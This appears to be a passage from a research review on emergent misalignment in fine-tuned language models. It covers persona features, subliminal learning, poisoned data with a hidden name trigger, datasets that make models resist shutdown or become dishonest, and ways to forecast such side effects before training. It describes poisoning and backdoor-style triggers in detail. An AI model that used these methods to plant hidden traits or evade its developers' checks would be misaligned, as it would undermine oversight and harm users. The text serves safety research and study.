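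The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The health advice seems to have suppressed the side effect without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code that caused it. This fast recovery resembles the wrapper experiments, in which a little further training brought back an old ability.

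### Two explanations of the breadth

Researchers still dispute why narrow data has such broad effects. Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. In the inference explanation, the training examples are evidence about what kind of author would write them. Fine-tuning shifts the model's representation of the author, and because the model uses that representation on every subject, its behaviour changes on all of them. In the accumulation explanation, the broad effects are a by-product of gradient descent. Some weights that help the model write flawed code also affect other behaviour, and the unintended changes add up over thousands of examples.

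A small calculation shows how the inference explanation accounts for the security-course control. Suppose one author in 100 is malicious, and that malicious authors put security flaws in 90% of their programs while other authors do so in 30%. Each flawed program then triples the odds that its author is malicious. After five flawed programs from the same author, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a course, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds stay at 1:99. Training could have a similar effect on a language model by strengthening whichever representation best predicts the examples, though the model does not literally perform this calculation.

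The accumulation explanation is consistent with the control result but doesn't predict it. A different request changes the activations, and therefore how much the training gradient overlaps with the gradients of other behaviours, but the explanation doesn't imply that the overlap will shrink.

| Test | Inference predicts | Accumulation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reframe the same bad answers as harmless | Much less misalignment | No definite result |
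| Spread a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects | More misalignment, because the evidence points to a generally bad author | Less, because each subject contributes fewer similar updates |
| Prevent training from using the author representation | Little broad misalignment | Misalignment through other shared weights |

The two explanations are closer than the table suggests. If flawed code and criminal advice both depend on the same persona feature, their gradients will overlap through that feature. The practical difference is how much of the side effect comes from a few such features and how much from many unrelated overlaps.

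Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B mostly support the inference explanation. Bad examples spread over four subjects did more harm than the same number from one, and keeping a set of persona directions out of the activations during training prevented the misalignment. But the security-course control, which gives the insecure code an educational framing, did not reduce misalignment on that model. After 375 training steps, models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the same code without it. The control did work on a larger model from the same family in Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). Relabelling the insecure code as a requested security exercise lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero in 800 answers, and two further training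 runs also gave zero.

### Looking for the overlap in the gradients

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested the accumulation explanation directly in *Follow the Gradient*, by checking whether the gradients of insecure code point in the same direction as those of harmful answers. They used the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matching secure ones. They collected harmful answers from models that had become misaligned, and measured how similar each code example's gradient was to the gradients of those answers. Their score is the probability that a random insecure example has a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example does, so 0.5 means no relationship.

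The score rose from 0.552 before fine-tuning to 0.604 in the misaligned version of a Qwen coding model, and from 0.431 to 0.865 in a Mistral model. The link between insecure code and harmful answers was clearer after fine-tuning, and in Mistral it was absent beforehand. This counts against the simplest version of accumulation, in which overlaps in the original weights determine the side effect. However, Reddy and colleagues used only the last four transformer blocks to save computing time, so they could have missed an overlap in the weights of earlier layers.

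Nadaf used another measure, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, and calculated how the first training step would change it. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step on insecure code raised this measure more than the first step on the educational version did. The framing of the examples therefore matters from the first step, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two had in common. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did, so a developer who looked only at this result would have worried more about the harmless data.

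### Does a persona explain which answers go wrong?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 chat prompts lay from the average training prompt in a model's activations before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how harmful its answers were. In all 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This pattern would be unexpected if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, because that character should appear whatever the user asks.

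They used a broader set of prompts to compare this with original models that they had instructed to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four such models, but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. For fine-tuned models, it averaged about −0.75 on the same prompts.

The correlations make individual answers look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that worked best. With the three sets of bad advice, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That tendency was absent for insecure code, but the correlation appeared there too. The results are good evidence against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but they don't rule out a persona feature that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data.

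When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. The internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers also varied with the dataset. In an Olmo model, the directions were similar after training on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

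Because of this difference, removing one fine-tuned model's misalignment direction from another can make the second model more misaligned. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, an Olmo model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

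### The search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a search like OpenAI's on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17% to 35% of the model's answers misaligned. They then compared it with a version trained on good answers from the same subject, rather than with the original model, so changes that came only from the subject cancelled out.

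Most of the latents with the largest changes had no clear connection with alignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. But in every model, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusals and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidate latents per model from their descriptions, and one in five produced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" latent in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

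They also steered with latents chosen at random from those that had changed most, a control that some other studies of fine-tuned models lack. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rate for a random latent averaged 0.2% or less, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The descriptions therefore helped to find influential latents, although most of the chosen latents had little effect. The ranking by change in activation again did not identify which latents mattered. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict whether it could reverse it. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not restore the misaligned models across all three subjects.

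To find out what kind of text these features came from, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the influential latents. They used an open collection because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers.

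Training text can therefore activate a persona feature strongly without making the model adopt the persona. Adoption may depend on the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing, which the study does not separate. Under the inference explanation, the form might matter because a harmful answer to a user is much stronger evidence about who is answering than a story about a villain is. Wang and colleagues also found human-written data less effective at causing misalignment. It made models broadly misaligned only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

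In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads instead of shared features. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which work separately. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far the head's output moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives were random, the expected number would be about 0.001.

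They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So five heads accounted for most of the misalignment in two versions and less than half in the third. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three versions started from the same model and were trained on bad advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues found similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir did not include insecure code, for which the directions differed most.

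Fine-tuning can only strengthen a feature the model already has, and persona directions appear very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B from its pretraining. At each snapshot, they had the model continue texts about an evil character and texts about a harmless one, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless character from those for the evil one. The resulting direction could steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. It might exist even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The direction kept changing as pretraining continued. Its earliest versions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Apertus-8B showed a similar pattern.

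### The same data and feature with different training methods

A developer could therefore find an "evil" direction long before any fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether fine-tuning would use it. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, once with LoRA at rank 32 and once with full fine-tuning, and used good and bad medical advice for comparison. These are the rates of misaligned answers for the chat version of the model:

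| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on bad medical advice made the model misaligned under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but training on insecure code did so only under LoRA. The figures for code combine four training runs with 3,200 answers per method. In a fifth run, LoRA again produced much more misalignment than full fine-tuning. The rates are low, and in one of the five runs LoRA produced almost no misalignment. But full fine-tuning stayed at or below 0.75% in every run, and the difference remained when both methods used the same training program and learning rate.

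Drake and Eberstadt also estimated a persona direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code with LoRA moved the model's activations towards this direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a separate set of answers, both methods moved the chat model away from it, but LoRA moved it much less. The evidence that LoRA leaves the model closer to the persona than full fine-tuning does is therefore stronger than the evidence that LoRA moves the model towards the persona.

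Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing flawed code, so training uses an existing persona, whereas full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism. Consistent with this, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model learned to write insecure code more often. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* had proposed a similar explanation but predicted a peak at intermediate ranks, arguing that very low ranks could not learn anything new. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, however, rank 1 failed to learn only at the lowest learning rate.

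Rank may not be the cause, because the rank-64 versions also fitted the training data more closely than the rank-1 versions. But closer fitting does not explain the result for full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA under matched settings.

The contrast may not hold for other models. Smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed little misalignment after LoRA training on insecure code at any rank. Nobody has compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in this way outside the Qwen2.5 family. Training GPT-4o on insecure code did misalign it, but Wang and colleagues do not report which method they used.

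Even so, the result shows that knowing the feature is not enough to predict the outcome. LoRA made the model misaligned and full fine-tuning did not, although the original model, the training data and the persona direction were the same. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the loss on insecure code changed as they pushed the original model's activations along that direction. The loss fell, and faster than the loss on secure code, which suggests that training could lower the loss by using the persona. But that measurement depends only on the original weights and the data, so it is the same for both methods and cannot predict which one will cause misalignment.

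## Forecasting side effects from a model's internals

A true forecast uses only the original model, the training data and the planned training method, because a developer needs it before deciding whether to start training. Nadaf's calculation of the first training step needed only the original weights and the training examples. Many methods that researchers call predictive also need the fine-tuned model. They can detect side effects in time to prevent a bad release, but only after the developer has paid for the training. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, for example, provided its early warning only after fine-tuning.

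### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Forecasts from internals would be most useful where nobody can see the problem by reading the data. The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, misalignment can spread in the same way through data that look completely benign, but only if the teacher and student share a base model. The effect also occurs with code and persists after all references to the trait are removed, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*.

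A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a small change in weights, $\delta$, gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by

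$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta .$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is $\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change whenever that change affects the numbers. A student that starts from different weights has different slopes, so the step that best imitates the same numbers may not resemble $\delta$.

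The factor $J^{\top}J$ also distorts the copy, because the student picks up very little of the parts of $\delta$ that barely affect the numbers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a direction from noisy evidence, and notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands of examples.

Researchers can also give a teacher its trait by steering it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students trained on a steered teacher's output always learned the steering direction, even when their answers did not show the trait. The strength of the trait in their answers correlated with how well the same direction worked when added to a model's activations. So researchers might be able to predict what training would do by adding the right direction to the original model.

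### A forecast from average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a forecast of this kind. (They are not the OpenAI group that found the toxic persona latent.) They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method starts by running the original model on each of the $n$ training examples and recording the activations at the last token. The average at layer $l$ is

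$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)} .$$

They then ask the original model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to its activations at every layer as it answers:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, \bar{h}^{(l)} .$$

For example, the share of the steered model's answers that mention pandas is the forecast of how often the fine-tuned model would mention them. This is ordinary steering, which changes no weights, except that the direction comes from the training data instead of from contrasting examples of a known concept.

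The test data came from models instructed to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom. The panda set consisted of number lists and the others of short answers to everyday requests. People and language models had filtered out anything that seemed related to the favourite. These are the rates for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
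|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the rise, and the one for New York had the wrong direction and was off by 80 percentage points. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the loss came from something the biased and ordinary data had in common. The method failed to forecast that drop too. Wang and colleagues count any forecast change below a threshold as a failure to predict and record it as zero, as they did for all four forecasts for the ordinary data.

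The way they chose $\alpha$ affects how useful the forecasts are. The main text describes taking the best result for $\alpha$ between 0 and 8, while an appendix describes taking the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can use only the second method, because the first requires comparing the forecasts with the outcome. Their safety experiments suggest that they used something closer to the second method. For two sets of harmless instructions, they reported the forecasts at $\alpha = 2$, just before the model's writing became incoherent, although the lower forecasts at $\alpha = 1$ were closer to the outcomes.

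A coherence rule still gives little idea of the size of an effect. With Reagan, the rate was 15% to 19% at $\alpha = 1$, depending on how many examples went into the average, and 18% to 21% at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 3$ it fell to 12% or less as the text became nonsense. No setting in that experiment came near the true 98.4%. If the rule was to take the highest coherent rate, the method could never have forecast a fall, because $\alpha = 0$ already gives the original rate. The value of $\alpha$ also doesn't depend on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, though Drake and Eberstadt found that this last choice can decide whether a side effect appears at all.

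The safety forecasts were weaker. Wang and colleagues tried 200 prompts designed to get around safety training, which drew unsafe answers from the original Qwen3-14B 40.75% of the time. After full fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the rate was 41.9% or 44.9%, depending on whether the instructions touched on safety topics. The rate was 45.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.9% after fine-tuning on secure code. The forecasts were 47.3% and 52.1% for the instructions and about 45% for both kinds of code, so a developer who relied on them would have worried more about the instructions, even though the code raised the rate more.

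Subtracting the average from the model's activations tests whether the forecast reflects something specific to the data. If it does, subtracting should have the opposite effect to adding. This held for Reagan, where the rate fell below the original 9.4%. But with the instructions on safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did. That forecast may therefore reflect how easily any disturbance disrupts refusals. An average of raw activations also includes whatever all text has in common. Subtracting the average for ordinary answers from it first would isolate what is distinctive about the data.

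### Forecasting how one value affects another

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested forecasts on a much larger set of side effects. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties. They trained separate copies of four base models on single values, and measured how each copy's choices changed in scenarios where two values conflict. If a model acted on some value in a fraction $a$ of scenarios before training and $a'$ after it, the effect was

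$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \ \text{ if } a' \geq a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, since it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

To forecast these effects, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a direction inside the base model. One method averaged the activations for answers that support the value and subtracted the average for answers that oppose it. They predicted that training on one value would most strengthen the values with the most similar directions. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on how similar the values' written descriptions were.

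An outside model also did much better when it compared example answers instead of descriptions, though not as well as the activations. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking, so it can help decide which values to test first but cannot rule out side effects on any of them.

Similarity-based methods are also limited because they forecast the same effect of A on B as of B on A, while the actual effects can differ. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect symmetric forecast would reach 0.89, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the effect of one value on another and the reverse effect. The first-order formula for a single training step predicts exact symmetry, so complete training runs seem to preserve only part of it.

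The similarities were much the same in all the models (average correlation 0.84), so a developer might be able to make rough forecasts about one model from another's activations.

### Detecting side effects after training

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, present a method for "predicting" side effects, but it needs the fine-tuned model. It does not need the fine-tuning data, so an outside auditor who has the weights of both models could use it. MNEME works in four steps:

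1. Run both models on about 200 million tokens of general text and train a crosscoder, the kind of joint dictionary that Shi, Han and colleagues used, on their activations at layer 14.
2. Estimate how strongly each model uses each latent, to see which latents fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened.
3. Have a language model describe each latent from the text that activates it most.
4. Have a language model sort the descriptions into subjects, such as chemistry or law.

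For the second step, let $h$ be one model's activations, $\hat{h}_{-j}$ the crosscoder's reconstruction without latent $j$, and $d_j$ the latent's direction in that model. The latent's strength is the multiple of $d_j$ that best fills the gap,

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert h - \hat{h}_{-j} - \beta\, d_j \rVert^2 .$$

If $\beta_j$ is larger in the fine-tuned model, training has strengthened the latent. In the unlearning experiments, Kassem and colleagues instead compared the lengths of each latent's two directions.

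The paper's introduction gives accuracies of up to 95% for unlearning, 85% for harmless fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment. The results sections give higher figures for the last two, 92.9% and 68.2%, without explaining the difference.

In the unlearning test, Kassem and colleagues trained three models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology, then checked which subjects on a standard knowledge test had also got worse. "Accuracy" here means the share of the truly degraded subjects that MNEME named:

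$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{degraded subjects that MNEME named}}{\text{all degraded subjects}} .$$

This measure is usually called recall, and it doesn't count false alarms. If 20 of the test's 57 subjects had got worse, a tool that flagged all 57 would score 100%. Random guessing scored 47%. Without knowing how many subjects MNEME flagged wrongly, a developer can't judge from a score of 95% how far to trust a warning.

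False alarms may not have been possible in the test on harmless fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues also report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that are correct). Random guessing had a recall of 49.9% and an F1 of 66.5%, which implies a precision of almost 100%. Random guesses can be that precise only if nearly everything on the list was a real side effect.

They also asked GPT-4o to predict the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning alone. On harmless fine-tuning it scored 94.1%, slightly better than MNEME, probably because published research had already shown that such training weakens refusals. On emergent misalignment it scored only 27.9%. This suggests that internals help more with unfamiliar side effects, but GPT-4o may also have scored lower because it named fewer side effects. In the misalignment test, another language model matched MNEME's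 descriptions against misbehaviour that was already known, so the test was not a blind search.

MNEME's main advantage is its list of changed concepts, which could suggest tests a developer had not thought of. Data2Behavior cannot do this, because the developer has to choose the test questions first. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that MNEME finds correlations and does not establish which changes cause a side effect. OpenAI's search in GPT-4o tested for causes by steering the model with each candidate latent.

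### When clean data activates a poisoned set

Data2Behavior assumes that a dataset's effect can be estimated from that dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it depends on what other data the developer adds. They had Qwen3-8B write number lists under an instruction to answer only in German, for users who introduced themselves as Michael. These were the poisoned examples, though they contained no German. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote without the instruction, for users with other names or none. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked ordinary questions as Michael:

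| Training data | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0% |
| The same 5,000, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 72% |

Users with other names still got responses in English. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German responses were most frequent (58.7%) when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never appeared when all or none were poisoned. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts, the effect disappeared.

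Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both a number task and the name Michael, so either could be the cue for German. Training attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversation contains no number tasks. The clean examples have the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the cue. In a simple regression model with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

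$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\, n_c)},$$

where $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, and $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and 100,000 closely matching clean ones raise this to 76%. Increasing the poisoned examples to 100,000 without clean data leaves it at about 3%.

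They chose those constants for illustration, so the close match with the German experiment is not independent evidence. The model also fails to explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data. But the effect was not limited to number lists:

- Old-fashioned bird names can give a model a 19th-century persona. Adding clean examples with current bird names raised the rate of such answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B.
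- A small image classifier learned to read a white patch as a sign of the digit 7. The error rate on patched digits it had never seen mislabelled rose from 9.8% to 60.5% when clean digits were added to its training.
- Examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that asked for it (a technique called inoculation prompting), left 6.7% of answers under that instruction misaligned. Replacing 80% of them with clean examples raised this to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% before any training.

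The third result depended on which clean data was used. The rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school mathematics, about the same as with no clean data. The figures are each run's highest rate during training, so the final rates may be lower.

Data2Behavior averages over the training data, so it would probably predict the wrong trend in the German case. Because the poisoned examples make up only 4.8% of the largest mixture, its forecast should weaken as a developer adds clean data, but the real effect grows from 0% to 72%. Wang and colleagues tested only datasets in which every example carried the trait, and acknowledge that mixtures would be harder. The test questions would also have to include the name Michael.

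The optimiser also mattered. When Gemma was trained with LoRA and plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam, it never answered Michael in German. A forecast based on the data's activations would be the same for both optimisers. Clarke and colleagues used constructed data and two small language models, so it is unclear how often ordinary datasets interact this way. Detection after training avoids part of the problem because it is done on the model that the whole mixture produced, but it still requires text that triggers the behaviour.

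### Forecasts that use no internals

The simplest alternative is to read the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models can predict side effects this way. They describe a case from Anthropic in which a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest. To study many such cases, they ran an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The search produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples. One contains answers to everyday questions, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

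The researchers showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so there are two ways to score the answers:

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
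| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The stricter score is more informative because when GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. 57% is far above chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to the weights or activations of the model being fine-tuned. This is evidence against the claim that side effects cannot be predicted without internals. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that language models would misjudge, so the side effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. They did not compare these forecasts with any based on activations.

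A reader has fewer clues when the data are lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and asked it to look for hidden preferences in their datasets, but it found none. Newer models might do better on the short written answers, but a list of numbers may contain nothing that a reader could connect with pandas.

A developer could instead predict side effects from how other datasets have affected other tasks. A dataset's subject alone is a poor guide. In results from Krishna and colleagues, training on film reviews raised the model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of one shop's product reviews from 63.6% to 85.6%, while training on another shop's product reviews lowered it to 40.0%. The mix of positive and negative labels can matter as much. A version trained on reviews that were about 20% negative scored 77.2% on film reviews, while one trained on reviews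 from the same source that were half negative scored 57.8%.

Krishna and colleagues summarised the table with four underlying traits, such as reasoning and sentiment, which account for about 75% of the variation. But the table covers only ten models and ten tasks, and four traits fitted to a table of random numbers that size would account for roughly 80% of the variation. The traits may be real, but the 75% figure is not evidence for them. Krishna and colleagues also did not use the traits to forecast the effects of a new dataset. *TuneAhead* (2026) does forecast the results of new training runs, using statistics of the data and a short trial run. It beat simpler methods over more than 1,300 runs, but it predicts performance on the task the developer is training for, so it would not have revealed side effects on other tasks.

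The most direct way to forecast side effects is to run a pilot by fine-tuning a small model, or training only briefly, and then testing the result broadly. Ye and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to search for their datasets, so their results give some idea of how well small models stand in for large ones. Of the datasets they found, 82% also caused the intended behaviour in a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family, and 72% did so in all five other models tested. For the datasets whose side effects three language models had all failed to predict, the share was 53%. These figures cover only side effects that the small model had shown, so they can't be used to estimate how many a pilot would miss. Some of the effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the same fine-tuning, so one pilot is not enough.

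Pilot runs can be fast enough to be a practical alternative to forecasts from internals. On one GPU, Data2Behavior took about seven and a half minutes for Qwen3-14B, while the LoRA fine-tuning it was meant to replace took 28 to 42 minutes. A developer who waited the extra half-hour would have seen the preference for New York collapse. The time saved would matter more with larger models and datasets, or with many candidate datasets to screen.

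Like Data2Behavior, a pilot reveals only what somebody tests for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists ways to widen the search, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. None of these requires a description of the model's features, although a list of changed concepts could help the auditors decide where to look.

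Using less data in a pilot is riskier than using a smaller model. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, found that alignment in GPT-2, a small early language model, failed abruptly once the amount of poisoned data passed a threshold, so a pilot with slightly less poisoned data would have looked safe. Clarke and colleagues also found a threshold. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German habit. A random 5% sample of their largest mixture would contain about 250 poisoned examples, so a pilot on that sample probably wouldn't reveal the habit.

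## Editing a located concept after training

A developer who knows where a model stores a fact could change the weights there directly, instead of training on examples and hoping that nothing else changes. Researchers call this model editing. It is a demanding test of the sufficiency claim, because the editor starts from a location inside the model, calculates the change to the weights and can account for other facts in that calculation. Most studies edit simple facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, because it is easy to check whether the model gives the new answer and still answers other questions as it did before.

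### Finding a fact by causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same sentence:

1. The researchers give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle", and record all its activations.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
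3. They repeat the noisy run but put one recorded vector back, at one token and one layer, and see how far the answer recovers.

The effect of that vector is the difference between two probabilities,

$$p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed 6.6 points and attention contributed 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

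### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory. The key $k$ is the vector of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The value stored under that key is $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes $k$ by averaging the neurons' activations over a number of short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A penalty in this search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. Finally, it changes the matrix to

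$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k},$$

which gives $W'k = v$ exactly.

Many other changes to $W$ would also give $W'k = v$, and the matrix $C$ decides among them. It equals $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys that the layer computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all the changes that store the new value, ROME's has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for those sample keys. The output for any other key $k'$ changes by

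$$(W' - W)\,k' = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top} C^{-1} k'}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}.$$

This resembles the side-effect formula for one training step, except that $C^{-1}$ stands between the two inputs and shrinks their overlap along directions common among other keys.

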